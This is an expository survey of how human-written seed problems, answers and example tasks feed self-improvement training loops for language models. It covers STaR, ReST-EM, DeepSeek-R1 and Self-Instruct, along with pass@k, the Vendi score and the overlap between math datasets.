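# Human-written problem sets and seed tasks in AI self-improvement loops

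## What seed tasks are and where they enter a self-improvement loop

In a self-improvement loop, a model attempts or writes tasks, a check filters or scores the results, and training on the results that pass produces the model for the next round. Researchers run these loops mostly on large language models, neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. The loops are attractive because training data from human experts is slow and expensive to collect. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without ongoing human annotation and in which each round reuses what earlier rounds produced. It describes an ideal system in which "Humans only bootstrap the system".

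Before a self-improvement loop runs, people have usually supplied tasks, answers, worked examples or starting programs. This material is the seed set, and its size and form vary widely. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) began with thousands of questions with known answers and a few examples of written-out reasoning. *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used 175 human-written example tasks to prompt a model to produce more like them. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, a theorem prover that learned from about one million mathematics problems in ordinary language, which another model translated into a formal language where software can check proofs.

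### The loop in five steps

Suppose the task is a mathematics question and the correct answer is on file. One turn of the loop then goes as follows.

1. Take a question from the pool.
2. Let the model attempt it, usually several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
3. Check each attempt, here by comparing its final answer with the one on file.
4. Keep the attempts that pass, or give every attempt a score.
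5. Update the model on the kept or scored attempts, and return to step 1.

People can contribute material at several of these steps. They write the question in step 1. For step 2, they may write examples that are included in the model's input to show the desired style of solution. For step 3, they write the answer or the tests that a program must pass. Many loops also expand a small seed set into a large training set before step 1, by translating, varying or imitating the seeds. This makes the human contribution harder to see, because a machine wrote the items but their subjects and style come from the seeds.

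The model itself is also a human contribution, and probably the largest. A loop starts from a base model, a network that has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing. Fine-tuning trains that network further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which makes outputs like them more probable. Some loops fine-tune the model in step 5, using the attempts that passed as the examples.

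Others use reinforcement learning, which makes attempts that earned a high reward more likely and those that earned a low reward less likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the variant in which an automatic check decides the reward. A correct answer earns a fixed amount and anything else earns zero, so no second network has to estimate what a human judge would prefer. In *ReSyn* (2026), the model produces a group of candidate solutions to one question, a verifier scores each 1 or 0, and training adjusts the model's parameters to favour the solutions that scored 1.

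Zelikman and colleagues point out that keeping only successful attempts for fine-tuning approximates a reinforcement learning objective, because a wrong answer earns zero reward and so drops out of the update. With either method, a question that the model never answers correctly contributes nothing to training unless the loop has some other way to use it.

### Four kinds of seed, three jobs

Seed tasks come in four kinds. The simplest is a problem statement alone. The second adds the answer, which step 3 needs. The third is a worked demonstration, which also includes a rationale, the written reasoning that leads from the question to the answer. Demonstrations are expensive to produce, and Zelikman and colleagues judge it infeasible to write large sets of rationales by hand for each interesting problem. The fourth is a starting program that already runs, which the loop then edits and scores.

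These seeds can start a search, serve as patterns to imitate, or supply answers for checking. Which of these a seed can do depends partly on the rest of the loop. If a problem is stated in ordinary language without an answer, a checker that works by matching answers can't use it. The same problem stated in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof uses, doesn't need an answer, because software can verify any proof or disproof the search finds. Self-Instruct's 175 tasks serve mainly as patterns. STaR needs human-written rationales as patterns and human-written answers for checking, in very different amounts. A starting program begins a search and constrains the early edits, but someone still has to provide a way to score the results.

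A claim that a method needs very few human examples may refer only to the demonstrations. The method may still use thousands of human answers for checking.

Seeds also differ in how long they stay in the loop. STaR draws on the same training questions in round after round. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), on small models that handle images and text, describes a catalogue of suspected weaknesses, written by people, that steered the search for failures from the first round. The catalogue was only an initial condition. Over 300 rounds a teacher model re-ranked some entries, rewrote some and abandoned others. (The word has another use, too: *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) speaks of a "seed model", meaning the model from which a loop starts.)

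### Pass rate and pass@k

The pass rate of a problem is the share of a model's attempts at it that succeed. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems on which one attempt by their model, Codex, succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and the pass rate is p, then

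pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For the hardest of the three problems, the chance of at least one success is about 5% in ten attempts and about 39% in a hundred. A loop that makes a hundred attempts per problem can therefore get training data from a problem that a single attempt would almost never solve.

Nobody knows p exactly, so Chen and colleagues draw n attempts per problem (200 in their case), count the successes, and compute the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. With four attempts and one success, three of the six possible pairs include the success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Putting the observed success rate of one in four directly into the formula gives 0.44, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

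A model may be able to solve a problem even if its measured pass rate is zero. With a true pass rate of 0.005, it would fail all 50 attempts about 78% of the time. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, points out that finite sampling cannot distinguish an impossible solution from a very rare one, and proposes asking whether successes occur often enough to find within a feasible budget. Successes can also be misleading. When answers are easy to guess, enough attempts will hit the right one by accident, so Qu recommends reading a sample of the successful attempts to check whether the reasoning is sound.

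Pass rate also serves as the measure of difficulty, and it depends on both the problem and the model. *HTPO* (2026) describes difficulty as "not an absolute property of a prompt". *SPEED-RL* (2025) tested two models of the same family on 1,000 problems from one mathematics collection, with each model attempting each problem 50 times. The model with 1.5 billion parameters never solved about 34% of the problems, and the model with 7 billion never solved 25.8%. Some of the problems that were useless for the smaller model were therefore usable for the larger one.

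### Number, breadth and difficulty

Seed sets vary in size, breadth (how many different kinds of task or skill they cover) and difficulty. A set of 1,000 additions of two three-digit numbers is twenty times larger than a set of 50 problems, five from each of ten fields such as geometry, probability and mechanics, but it is much narrower. Difficulty is separate from size and breadth, and it depends on the model. A model that gets 99% of the additions right has little left to learn from them, however many there are, while a much weaker model might find them a good starting point and make no progress on the mechanics problems.

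Counting items is easy. Breadth needs a measure, and a common one is the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from the way ecologists count the effective number of species in a population. It takes a similarity function chosen by the user, which gives 1 for identical items and, in the simplest case, 0 for items with nothing in common. For n items, write all the pairwise similarities into an n-by-n table K, divide by n, and find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the result. These are never negative and they sum to one, so they behave like a set of proportions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

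Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), with 0 log 0 counted as 0.

If four items form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs, the table splits into two blocks of ones, and dividing it by four gives eigenvalues of 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. Their entropy is log 2, and the score is the exponential of that, so the four items count as two. If three of the items were identical and the fourth had no similarity to them, the nonzero eigenvalues would be 3/4 and 1/4 and the score would be about 1.75, because an uneven mixture counts for less than an even one.

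Under the same rough assumptions (all additions are identical, problems within a field are identical, and fields are entirely dissimilar), the 1,000 sums score 1 and the 50 problems score 10. Real sets fall in between. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 20.0 for the 175 Self-Instruct tasks, based on the similarity of a model's numerical representations of their meaning.

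That figure depends on the similarity function used to compute it. A function that compared digits would rate the additions as varied. The score also doesn't measure quality. Fifty lines of unrelated nonsense would score very high, and Friedman and Dieng advise pairing the score with a measure of quality.

### The experiment that would isolate the seeds

In principle, a simple experiment could measure how much the seeds affect what the model can do at the end. It would keep the base model, compute and checker fixed, run the loop with different seed sets, and test each resulting model on held-out problems, which appear neither among the seeds nor among anything the loop derived from them. The experiment would vary the number, breadth and difficulty of the seeds one at a time, holding the other two constant.

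When seed sets of different sizes are compared at equal compute, a loop over 50 problems visits each one twenty times as often as a loop over 1,000, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of repetition. The choice of held-out test also affects the comparison, because a test made of arithmetic problems would favor a seed set made of arithmetic problems. Yu and colleagues observe that research on self-play, in which models generate their own training experience, has largely overlooked the amount of seed data, its distribution and its match with the test domain.

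*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) uses nearly the right design to test a related question, whether it matters who writes the tasks. A 4-billion-parameter model learned from its own tasks in one arm and from tasks written by a 27-billion-parameter model in the other. In both arms, the 4-billion model solved the tasks and a program interpreter checked its solutions. The experiment repeated each arm at least six times, but the paper still describes the resulting comparisons as weak tests. The tasks were short programs, which leave little room for a better writer to produce better tasks. A seed experiment on a large model would need at least as many repetitions and would cost far more.

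### Seeds and what the model already knew

A bigger difficulty is that the base model has already read much of the material people draw seeds from. Chen and colleagues wrote their 164 test problems by hand because their models had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, where more than ten repositories held solutions to problems from a single programming contest site.

Mathematics has the same problem. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test, from the first 60% of each problem's text, while Llama3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8%. When researchers trained the same Qwen model with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information from the human answers, so most of the gain on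 that test apparently did not depend on those answers, though the questions were still used and may have mattered. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards. The reason is disputed, and one possible explanation is that Qwen had memorised test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore recommends using uncontaminated tests and, where feasible, several families of models.

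Clean tests do not remove the confound, because a base model may have learned the skill without having seen the test problems. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that strong reasoning is already latent in pretrained weights and that very few examples can surface it. If so, the model may have learned very little from a small seed set that produces a large gain.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) reversed the ideal experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, keeping the task fixed and varying the base model. Their toy task was to produce one particular film quotation. They fine-tuned some copies of a model to make the quotation more likely and others to make it nearly impossible, then applied the same all-or-nothing reward to both groups. The primed copies learned quickly, but the suppressed ones never produced the quotation, so they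 received no reward and learned nothing. Anyone who tested only one of these base models would have misjudged the task. Clay and colleagues also found that a reward with partial credit can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows, so the limit depends on the combination of model and reward.

More prior knowledge can also make seeds look less useful. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled how many hard problems appeared in a model's pretraining data. Reinforcement learning helped most after limited exposure to problems of 7 to 10 operations, where it added more than 22 points of pass@128 on problems of 15 to 20 operations. It added only a modest amount when pretraining had already covered much of the material. The same problems could therefore look like excellent seeds or nearly useless ones, depending on the starting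 model.

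## Questions with known answers: STaR and later reasoning loops

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) works only if the base model can already answer some of the questions. Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters, to write out its reasoning before answering. They could not get the method started with GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on addition. Each round of training has five steps.

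1. Place a few worked examples (question, rationale, answer) in front of a training question and let the model write a rationale and an answer. Do this once for every question in the set.
2. Keep the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. Return to the questions the model got wrong and ask again, this time with the right answer marked as a hint. If the new rationale ends in that answer, keep it too, but delete the hint, so that the example reads as if the model had found the answer unaided. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization.
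4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept in steps 2 and 3.
5. Start again from step 1 with the fine-tuned model, until accuracy stops rising.

Step 4 starts from the original model every time to limit overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

One question in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, is how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog. The options are "reproduce", "bark", "do many things", "clone" and "jump up". GPT-J first answered incorrectly. When given the question again with "bark" marked as correct, it wrote that dogs bark to communicate with each other, so the answer is "bark". Because this answer matches the known one, the loop removes the hint and adds the question, rationale and answer to the fine-tuning set. In the next round, the fine-tuned model tries the question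 again without the hint. If it succeeds, its new rationale replaces the hinted one, because the loop builds a new fine-tuning set each round.

### A few rationales, thousands of answers

STaR used roughly a thousand answered questions for every rationale, though summaries often mention only the handful of rationales. For CommonsenseQA, people had written ten rationales (the paper's appendix prints seven of them) and 9,741 training questions with answers. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the prompt contained six worked examples and the training set contained 7,473 questions with answers. The loop uses the answers to check the first attempt and again as the hint.

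The few rationales that started the process also helped during fine-tuning. When Zelikman and colleagues kept these worked examples in the model's input at that stage, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 60.9% to 68.8% without rationalization and from 69.9% to 72.5% with it. Keeping them in the prompt in later rounds also seemed to keep the model's rationales close to the originals in style.

The results date from 2022 and the scores are very low by current standards, so the comparisons between rows matter more than the levels.

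| Accuracy (%) | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned to give the answer directly | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3 (about 30 times larger) fine-tuned to give the answer directly | 73.0 | – |

With STaR, GPT-J nearly matched a far larger model on CommonsenseQA. Both models had the same human answers to learn from, but STaR made better use of them by turning them into rationales.

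GSM8K also allows a comparison between STaR and training on human-written solutions, and STaR does worse. The set includes a full human-written solution to every problem, but STaR used only a handful of worked solutions, in its prompt. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on the human solutions and reached 20.6%, about twice STaR's score. The same model trained to give only the final answer reached 5.2%, close to GPT-J's 5.8%, which suggests that the two models were about equally strong to begin with. This is not a clean test, because the set-ups differed (Cobbe and colleagues let their model use a calculator). Still, for a small model on this set, the human rationales that STaR left out were probably more useful than the ones it generated.

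### Unsolved questions and bad reasoning

A question that the model cannot answer even with the hint adds nothing to training. Write xᵢ for a question, yᵢ for the answer on file, and r̂ᵢ and ŷᵢ for the rationale and answer the model produces. Without hints, STaR approximately follows the gradient

∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ) ].

The first factor is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that output more probable. Rationalization gets around the zeros by drawing the rationale from p(r | x, y), where the model has seen the answer, instead of p(r | x).

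How much the hint helps depends on the task. On CommonsenseQA, the final training set covered 86.7% of the questions, leaving about 1,300 unused. On GSM8K, it covered only 28.7% of the 7,473 problems, leaving about 5,300 unused, and the hint added just 0.5%, or fewer than 40 problems. Knowing the final number presumably doesn't help the model much in writing the steps that lead to it. Accuracy on GSM8K was 10.1% without rationalization and 10.7% with it, but the second figure includes ten extra rounds, which may account for some of the gain.

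Zelikman and colleagues also ran the loop on addition, using machine-generated sums. Without hints, the model made little progress on sums of a given length until it could do the next shorter length. With hints (rationalization), it learned several lengths at once. So a loop without hints needs seed problems that get harder gradually, while hints can sometimes make up for gaps in difficulty.

Filtering by final answer can also let bad reasoning into the training set. Random guessing gets about 20% of five-way multiple-choice questions right, and simple word-matching heuristics get about 30%. Hints make the problem worse, because the model can copy the marked answer and write any reasoning before it. For example, one CommonsenseQA question asks where the courthouse of an American town is likely to be. Given the correct answer as a hint, GPT-J wrote that the capital city is the location of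 the capital of a state, and concluded that the answer was the center of town. The filter keeps this rationale because it checks only the answer.

Zelikman and colleagues tried to reach the hard questions by sampling more attempts per question, with more randomness, but got worse models. More of the right answers came from faulty reasoning, and on addition problems the written steps eventually degenerated into nonsense.

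### ReST-EM: more attempts and no hints

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), a group mostly at Google DeepMind, dropped rationalization in *Beyond Human Data* because it had substantially increased the number of solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning in their preliminary experiments. Their method, ReST-EM, samples many solutions to each problem, keeps the correct ones, fine-tunes the base model on them and repeats. They ran it on Google's PaLM 2 models, with 32 attempts at each mathematics problem and 64 at each programming problem. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. Extra sampling helped here but hurt in STaR. An obvious possible reason is that PaLM 2 is stronger than STaR's base model, but neither paper isolates the cause.

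People supplied 7,500 training problems from MATH, a set of competition problems with answers, and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS, with tests to check the programs. Accuracy on held-out MATH problems rose by about 6 points for both a smaller and a larger PaLM 2 model, mostly in the first round. The larger model scored 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop raised accuracy more than extra sampling did.

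On APPS, a second round made the model worse on new problems. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising in both domains, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would affect APPS more because it has about a third as many problems. This is plausible, but the two sets also differ in subject and in how the checker works, so size may not fully explain the difference.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of the number of questions more directly with one round of training on subsets of MATH. A thousand questions produced a significant gain. Four thousand did slightly worse than two thousand, which they attributed to noise between training runs, though they could not afford to repeat the runs to check. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a thousand questions help substantially, but it doesn't reliably show how performance changes with more.

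Singh and colleagues also compared training on human-written rationales with training on the model's own. The model had found at least one correct solution to about 5,000 of the 7,500 human-written MATH questions. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on one human-written solution to each of those questions, and another copy on one randomly chosen model-written solution to each. The second copy did better. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would have written anyway. Together with the GSM8K figures, this suggests that the value of human rationales depends on how good the model's own are. Singh and colleagues list the need to collect problems from people as a limitation for any new task.

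### DeepSeek-R1: questions without demonstrations

By 2025 the worked examples had become optional. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned by reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, with no demonstrations of reasoning beforehand. It still needed questions. In the supplement to their article in *Nature*, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, list the prompts by type:

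| Type | Prompts | Source or form |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | exam and competition problems |
| Code | 17,000 | programming competition problems, with a further 8,000 bug fixes from GitHub |
| Science | 22,000 | multiple-choice questions, mostly chemistry and biology |
| Logic | 15,000 | puzzles from the web and machine-generated puzzles |
| General | 66,000 | writing, factual questions, role-play |

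The first four types make up the reasoning data, about 80,000 prompts whose responses are checked automatically. The general prompts were added only for the later model, DeepSeek-R1, and separate networks scored the responses to them.

STaR's problem with lucky guesses also affects this set. More than a quarter of the reasoning prompts are science questions with four to eight options, so blind guessing answers them correctly between 12.5% and 25% of the time. DeepSeek-AI left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, so this kind of loop can't use a large part of what competition authors write.

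DeepSeek-R1 used demonstrations again, for reasons DeepSeek-AI call "primarily product-driven". Human annotators rewrote some of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then imitated the rewritten examples on more data, and people checked the output. The scores in the preprint of the same work, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), fit that description. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 77.9%. The first stage of DeepSeek-R1, fine-tuned on the demonstrations, scored 59.0%. Reinforcement learning on the questions raised that to 74.0%, and the finished model reached 79.8%. Demonstrations from a more capable source might have done better, since these began as another model's output. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's high score shows that a strong base model can score well without them.

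A step between the two main stages of reinforcement learning closely resembles STaR without hints. DeepSeek-AI sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt from the partly trained model and kept the correct ones. It then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 of these responses, plus about 200,000 examples unrelated to reasoning.

The base model had still seen demonstrations, since DeepSeek-AI say that its pretraining data included a large amount of mathematics and code, and so a significant volume of written reasoning. Some of this reasoning was on web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. They say this exposure is why the base model can produce plausible candidate solutions, which reinforcement learning then sorts.

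### Who wrote the questions

DeepSeek-AI says its mathematics prompts came only from competitions held before 2023. The sources of the public problem sets behind most open reasoning models are known in more detail.

OpenAI paid contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Surge AI, to write the 8,500 problems and solutions in GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues avoided scraping the web because it introduces errors, and they estimate that fewer than 2% of GSM8K's problems are broken. The set is not purely human, since the contractors could start from questions that GPT-3 had generated.

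The problems in MATH were written for teenagers. According to *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), the dataset's 12,500 problems come from contests such as the AMC and the AIME, which have tested the best young mathematicians in the United States for decades. Many are on the website of Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), where students post and discuss competition problems. The difficulty levels in MATH, from 1 to 5, follow those of AoPS.

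NuminaMath is much larger, with about 860,000 problems, and its biggest part is about 275,000 questions from Chinese school exams. By number of problems, the people who set those exams are the main authors behind open mathematical training data. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) describes how the compilers built the set. They gathered exam PDFs and forum posts, extracted the text by optical character recognition, split it into problems and solutions, translated these into English, and rewrote the solutions in a uniform step-by-step format, with room for error at each stage.

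Other teams then filtered and edited such material for reinforcement learning. *DAPO* (2025) describes building DAPO-Math-17k, a widely used set of 17,000 problems, by collecting questions from the web and official competition sites and converting every answer to an integer, because integers are easy to check. When an answer is not an integer, a language model keeps the human-written mathematics but changes what the question asks for. For example, if the answer is (3 + √5)/2, the new question asks for a + b + c, where the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, and the file records 10.

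For *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) started with 643,374 problems from three existing collections and ended with 251,122. They wanted problems with a single checkable answer that a model could not easily guess. Their filters flagged 117,018 multiple-choice questions and 40,509 proofs, and they rewrote 47,010 of the multiple-choice questions as open ones. They also discarded problems from the larger sources if neither of two Llama models ever produced the listed answer. This removes problems whose listed answers are wrong, but also some of the hardest problems.

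The filtering raised the share of Orca-Math, a collection of machine-generated grade-school problems, from about 24% of the set to 33%, because the human-written problems failed to meet the requirements more often.

### How far the question sets overlap

These sets have different names and sizes, but they repeatedly draw on the same sources.

| Set | Problems | Where the questions came from |
|---|---|---|
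| GSM8K | 8,500 | hired writers |
| MATH | 12,500 | AMC, AIME and other contests |
| NuminaMath | about 860,000 | Chinese school exams, olympiads, AoPS, AMC and AIME, GSM8K, MATH, machine-generated problems |
| DeepScaleR | about 40,000 | AIME, AMC, two earlier collections |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 17,000 | AoPS and competition sites |
| OpenMathReasoning | 540,000 | AoPS forums |
| Big-Math | 251,122 | NuminaMath (including GSM8K), MATH, two competition collections |

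AIME problems appear in MATH and in a separate part of NuminaMath. DeepScaleR includes those from 1984 to 2023, according to *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025). AoPS is an even more common source. *AIPO* (2026) names it as an origin of DAPO-Math-17k. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), which introduced OpenMathReasoning, compares that dataset with two others taken from the AoPS forums at about the same time, one with 650,000 problems and the other with 68,000. The OpenMathReasoning team also used AoPS for its validation set, which consists of AIME and Harvard-MIT tournament problems from 2024 and 2025 only, to reduce the chance that models had already seen them.

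Albalak and colleagues give the best figures for how many individual problems the sets share, though these depend heavily on what counts as a duplicate. An exact text match removed only 4,229 problems, less than 1% of the pool. But the matches included 3,875 GSM8K problems, about half of that set, and most of their duplicates were in Orca-Math. Part of Orca-Math, a "synthetic" collection, was therefore apparently written by OpenAI's contractors for GSM8K.

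A second filter searched for problems with similar meaning, such as the same problem with different numbers. It flagged 7,694 of the 12,000 MATH problems in the pool and nearly all of GSM8K. This overstates the duplication, because Albalak and colleagues deliberately chose a loose threshold and acknowledge that the method groups some unrelated problems, especially short ones. The real overlap is between the two filters' counts.

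*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) leaves Big-Math out of its training set, citing uneven quality and more duplicates. It instead combines DAPO-Math-17k, DeepScaleR and a third collection, OR1, tracing each back to its sources and removing problems that appear more than once. Albalak and colleagues report that manual checks of Big-Math at their chosen threshold found no remaining duplicates. The two groups may have used different definitions of a duplicate.

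Researchers were still training on these problems in 2026. *AIPO* describes combining DAPO-Math-17k with 20,000 machine-generated science questions. *ReDiPPO* (2026) combines DAPO-Math-17k with 40,188 problems from another public set, DeepMath-103K, and *DLaR* (2026) uses DAPO-Math-17k for every model in its experiments. Improvements by several methods on DAPO-Math-17k, DeepScaleR and Big-Math are weaker evidence than improvements on three independent sets would be, because much of the material may come from the same contests and forum.

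Combining more problem sets helps less than the number of sets suggests. *CataOPD* (2026) draws on twelve public mathematical collections and reports no exact question overlap between its training and evaluation portions. But an exact-match check would miss copies in two of those collections, since MetaMathQA consists of reworded versions of existing questions and GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems.

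## Example instructions: Self-Instruct and related generators

Most requests people make of a chatbot have no known correct answer for a program to check against. For example, there are many good ways to write a letter turning down a job offer. Researchers teach models to handle such requests by instruction tuning, or fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses. In 2022 the public collections of these pairs came mostly from standard research tasks, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, and Wang and colleagues considered them too narrow.

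Self-Instruct has GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had only been pretrained, write new tasks that imitate the human-written seed tasks, then trains it on the results. The pool of tasks grows over many rounds, but Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model only once, at the end. So Self-Instruct mostly expands the seed set, and the human contribution is fairly easy to trace.

### How 175 tasks became 52,000

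Each seed task has an instruction and one instance, which consists of an input (if the task needs one) and a correct output. The pipeline then runs as follows.

1. Draw eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two written earlier by the model. List them as numbered tasks and let the model continue the list from number nine.
2. Ask the model whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible outputs. The prompt shows it 31 seed instructions with the right verdict for each.
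3. Let the model write instances, with complete examples from other tasks in the prompt. For most tasks it writes the input and then the output. For classification tasks it writes the possible labels first and then an input to fit each label.
4. Add an instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. Other rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, and instances that give the same input different outputs.
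5. Return to step 1 until the pool is large enough, then fine-tune GPT-3 on the generated tasks.

For classification tasks, the model writes the label before the input to correct a bias toward one label. When it wrote inputs first for a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences, so nearly all the examples had the same label.

In step 1, six of the eight examples in each prompt came from the 175 seeds, even when the pool held tens of thousands of machine-written tasks. The human tasks therefore influenced the last instructions about as directly as the first.

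ROUGE-L, the measure in step 4, compares two texts by their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occur in both in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. If that subsequence has L words and the two texts have m and n words, then in the usual balanced form

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n).

If the pool contains "Sort the given list ascendingly", the filter rejects "Sort the given list descendingly" because the two share four of their five words and score 8/10 = 0.8, even though the tasks are opposites. "Arrange these numbers from smallest to largest" is the same task as the first instruction, but it shares no words with it, so it scores 0 and passes. The filter keeps the wording varied, but varied wording is only a rough guide to whether the tasks are varied.

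### Faulty data and large gains

GPT-3 produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, about 300 instructions for every seed, for around $600 in fees. One of the researchers checked 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one instance for each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited it in 79%, and the output was acceptable in 58%. Only 54% met all three criteria. Wang and colleagues argue that the faulty examples are still useful because most have the right format or are partly correct.

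Their first test used 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of research tasks with written instructions. They scored each response from 0 to 100 by its ROUGE-L similarity to a reference answer.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 without fine-tuning | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT, OpenAI's own instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the collection's own training tasks | 49.5 |
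| GPT-3 fine-tuned on both sets | 51.6 |

Self-Instruct nearly matched InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on private user data and human-written responses. It scored 33 points higher than plain GPT-3, which usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should have. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer and then stop, which a few hundred examples could teach. Performance on this test did level off after a few hundred instructions.

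For the second test, members of the team wrote 252 instructions that users might give, on subjects such as email, social media and programming, and two of them rated the responses without knowing which model had produced them. If responses with minor errors count as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model came within 5 points of InstructGPT. Performance kept improving for longer than on the first test as the training data grew from the 175 seeds alone to about 16,000 generated instructions, and then nearly stopped improving. Better answers helped more than further instructions, as GPT-3 did 10 points better when fine-tuned on the same data with outputs rewritten by a newer version of InstructGPT.

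### Do varied seeds give varied tasks?

Wang and colleagues wrote the seed tasks with their labmates at the University of Washington at the start of the project, without consulting existing datasets. They aimed for diverse and interesting uses of language models. The set has 25 classification tasks and 150 others.

Self-Instruct claims that more diverse seeds lead to more diverse and better generated tasks, because coding tasks in the prompt, for example, make the model more likely to write coding tasks and also show it how to answer them. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it by varying the seeds. Its experiments vary the number of generated instructions and the quality of the outputs, always starting from the same 175 tasks.

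Self-Instruct checked whether its seeds resembled its tests by computing the ROUGE-L score between each seed instruction and the most similar test instruction. The average was 0.21 for the research tasks and 0.34 for the user-oriented ones, so the wording overlaps little. One instruction, "answer the following question", appeared in both the seeds and the user-oriented test, though with different questions after it. The kinds of task may overlap more, since the same group wrote the seeds and the user-oriented test with similar uses in mind. ROUGE-L would not detect this because it measures only shared words.

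Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, did vary the seeds, on a small scale. Their method needs only 15 human-written examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, divided into five sets of three. They repeatedly gave a model one set and had it write a fourth example. To compare the sets, they generated 2,000 examples from each, fine-tuned a separate copy of Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 model on each batch, and tested the copies on other Super-NaturalInstructions tasks.

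| Seeds | Score |
|---|---|
| Set 1 | 46.9 |
| Set 2 | 46.1 |
| Set 3 | 46.8 |
| Set 4 | 41.9 |
| Set 5 | 46.0 |
| 400 examples from each set | 46.1 |

Four of the five sets gave almost the same result. Set 4 did worse, apparently because of its format. Each seed has a field for constraints on the output, such as "answer True or False", but only one of the three seeds in set 4 filled it in. The model copied this pattern and left the field empty in 1,376 of the 2,000 examples it generated, compared with at most 880 for any other set.

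The mixture drew on five times as many seeds as any single set but did no better than most of the single sets. This is weak evidence against the claim that more varied seeds give better data, because all 15 seeds and the test came from one collection in one house style, and the experiment did not measure the variety of the generated tasks. A later section covers controlled tests of instruction variety, which provide better evidence.

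### Fifteen seeds and a stronger teacher

*Unnatural Instructions* has 68,478 examples, and a second step in which a model rephrased each instruction brought the total to 240,670. In a sample of 200 examples, 56.5% were correct, which is similar to Self-Instruct. The sample also contained 117 distinct kinds of task, so prompting a model with three examples at a time can produce far more kinds of task than those examples contain.

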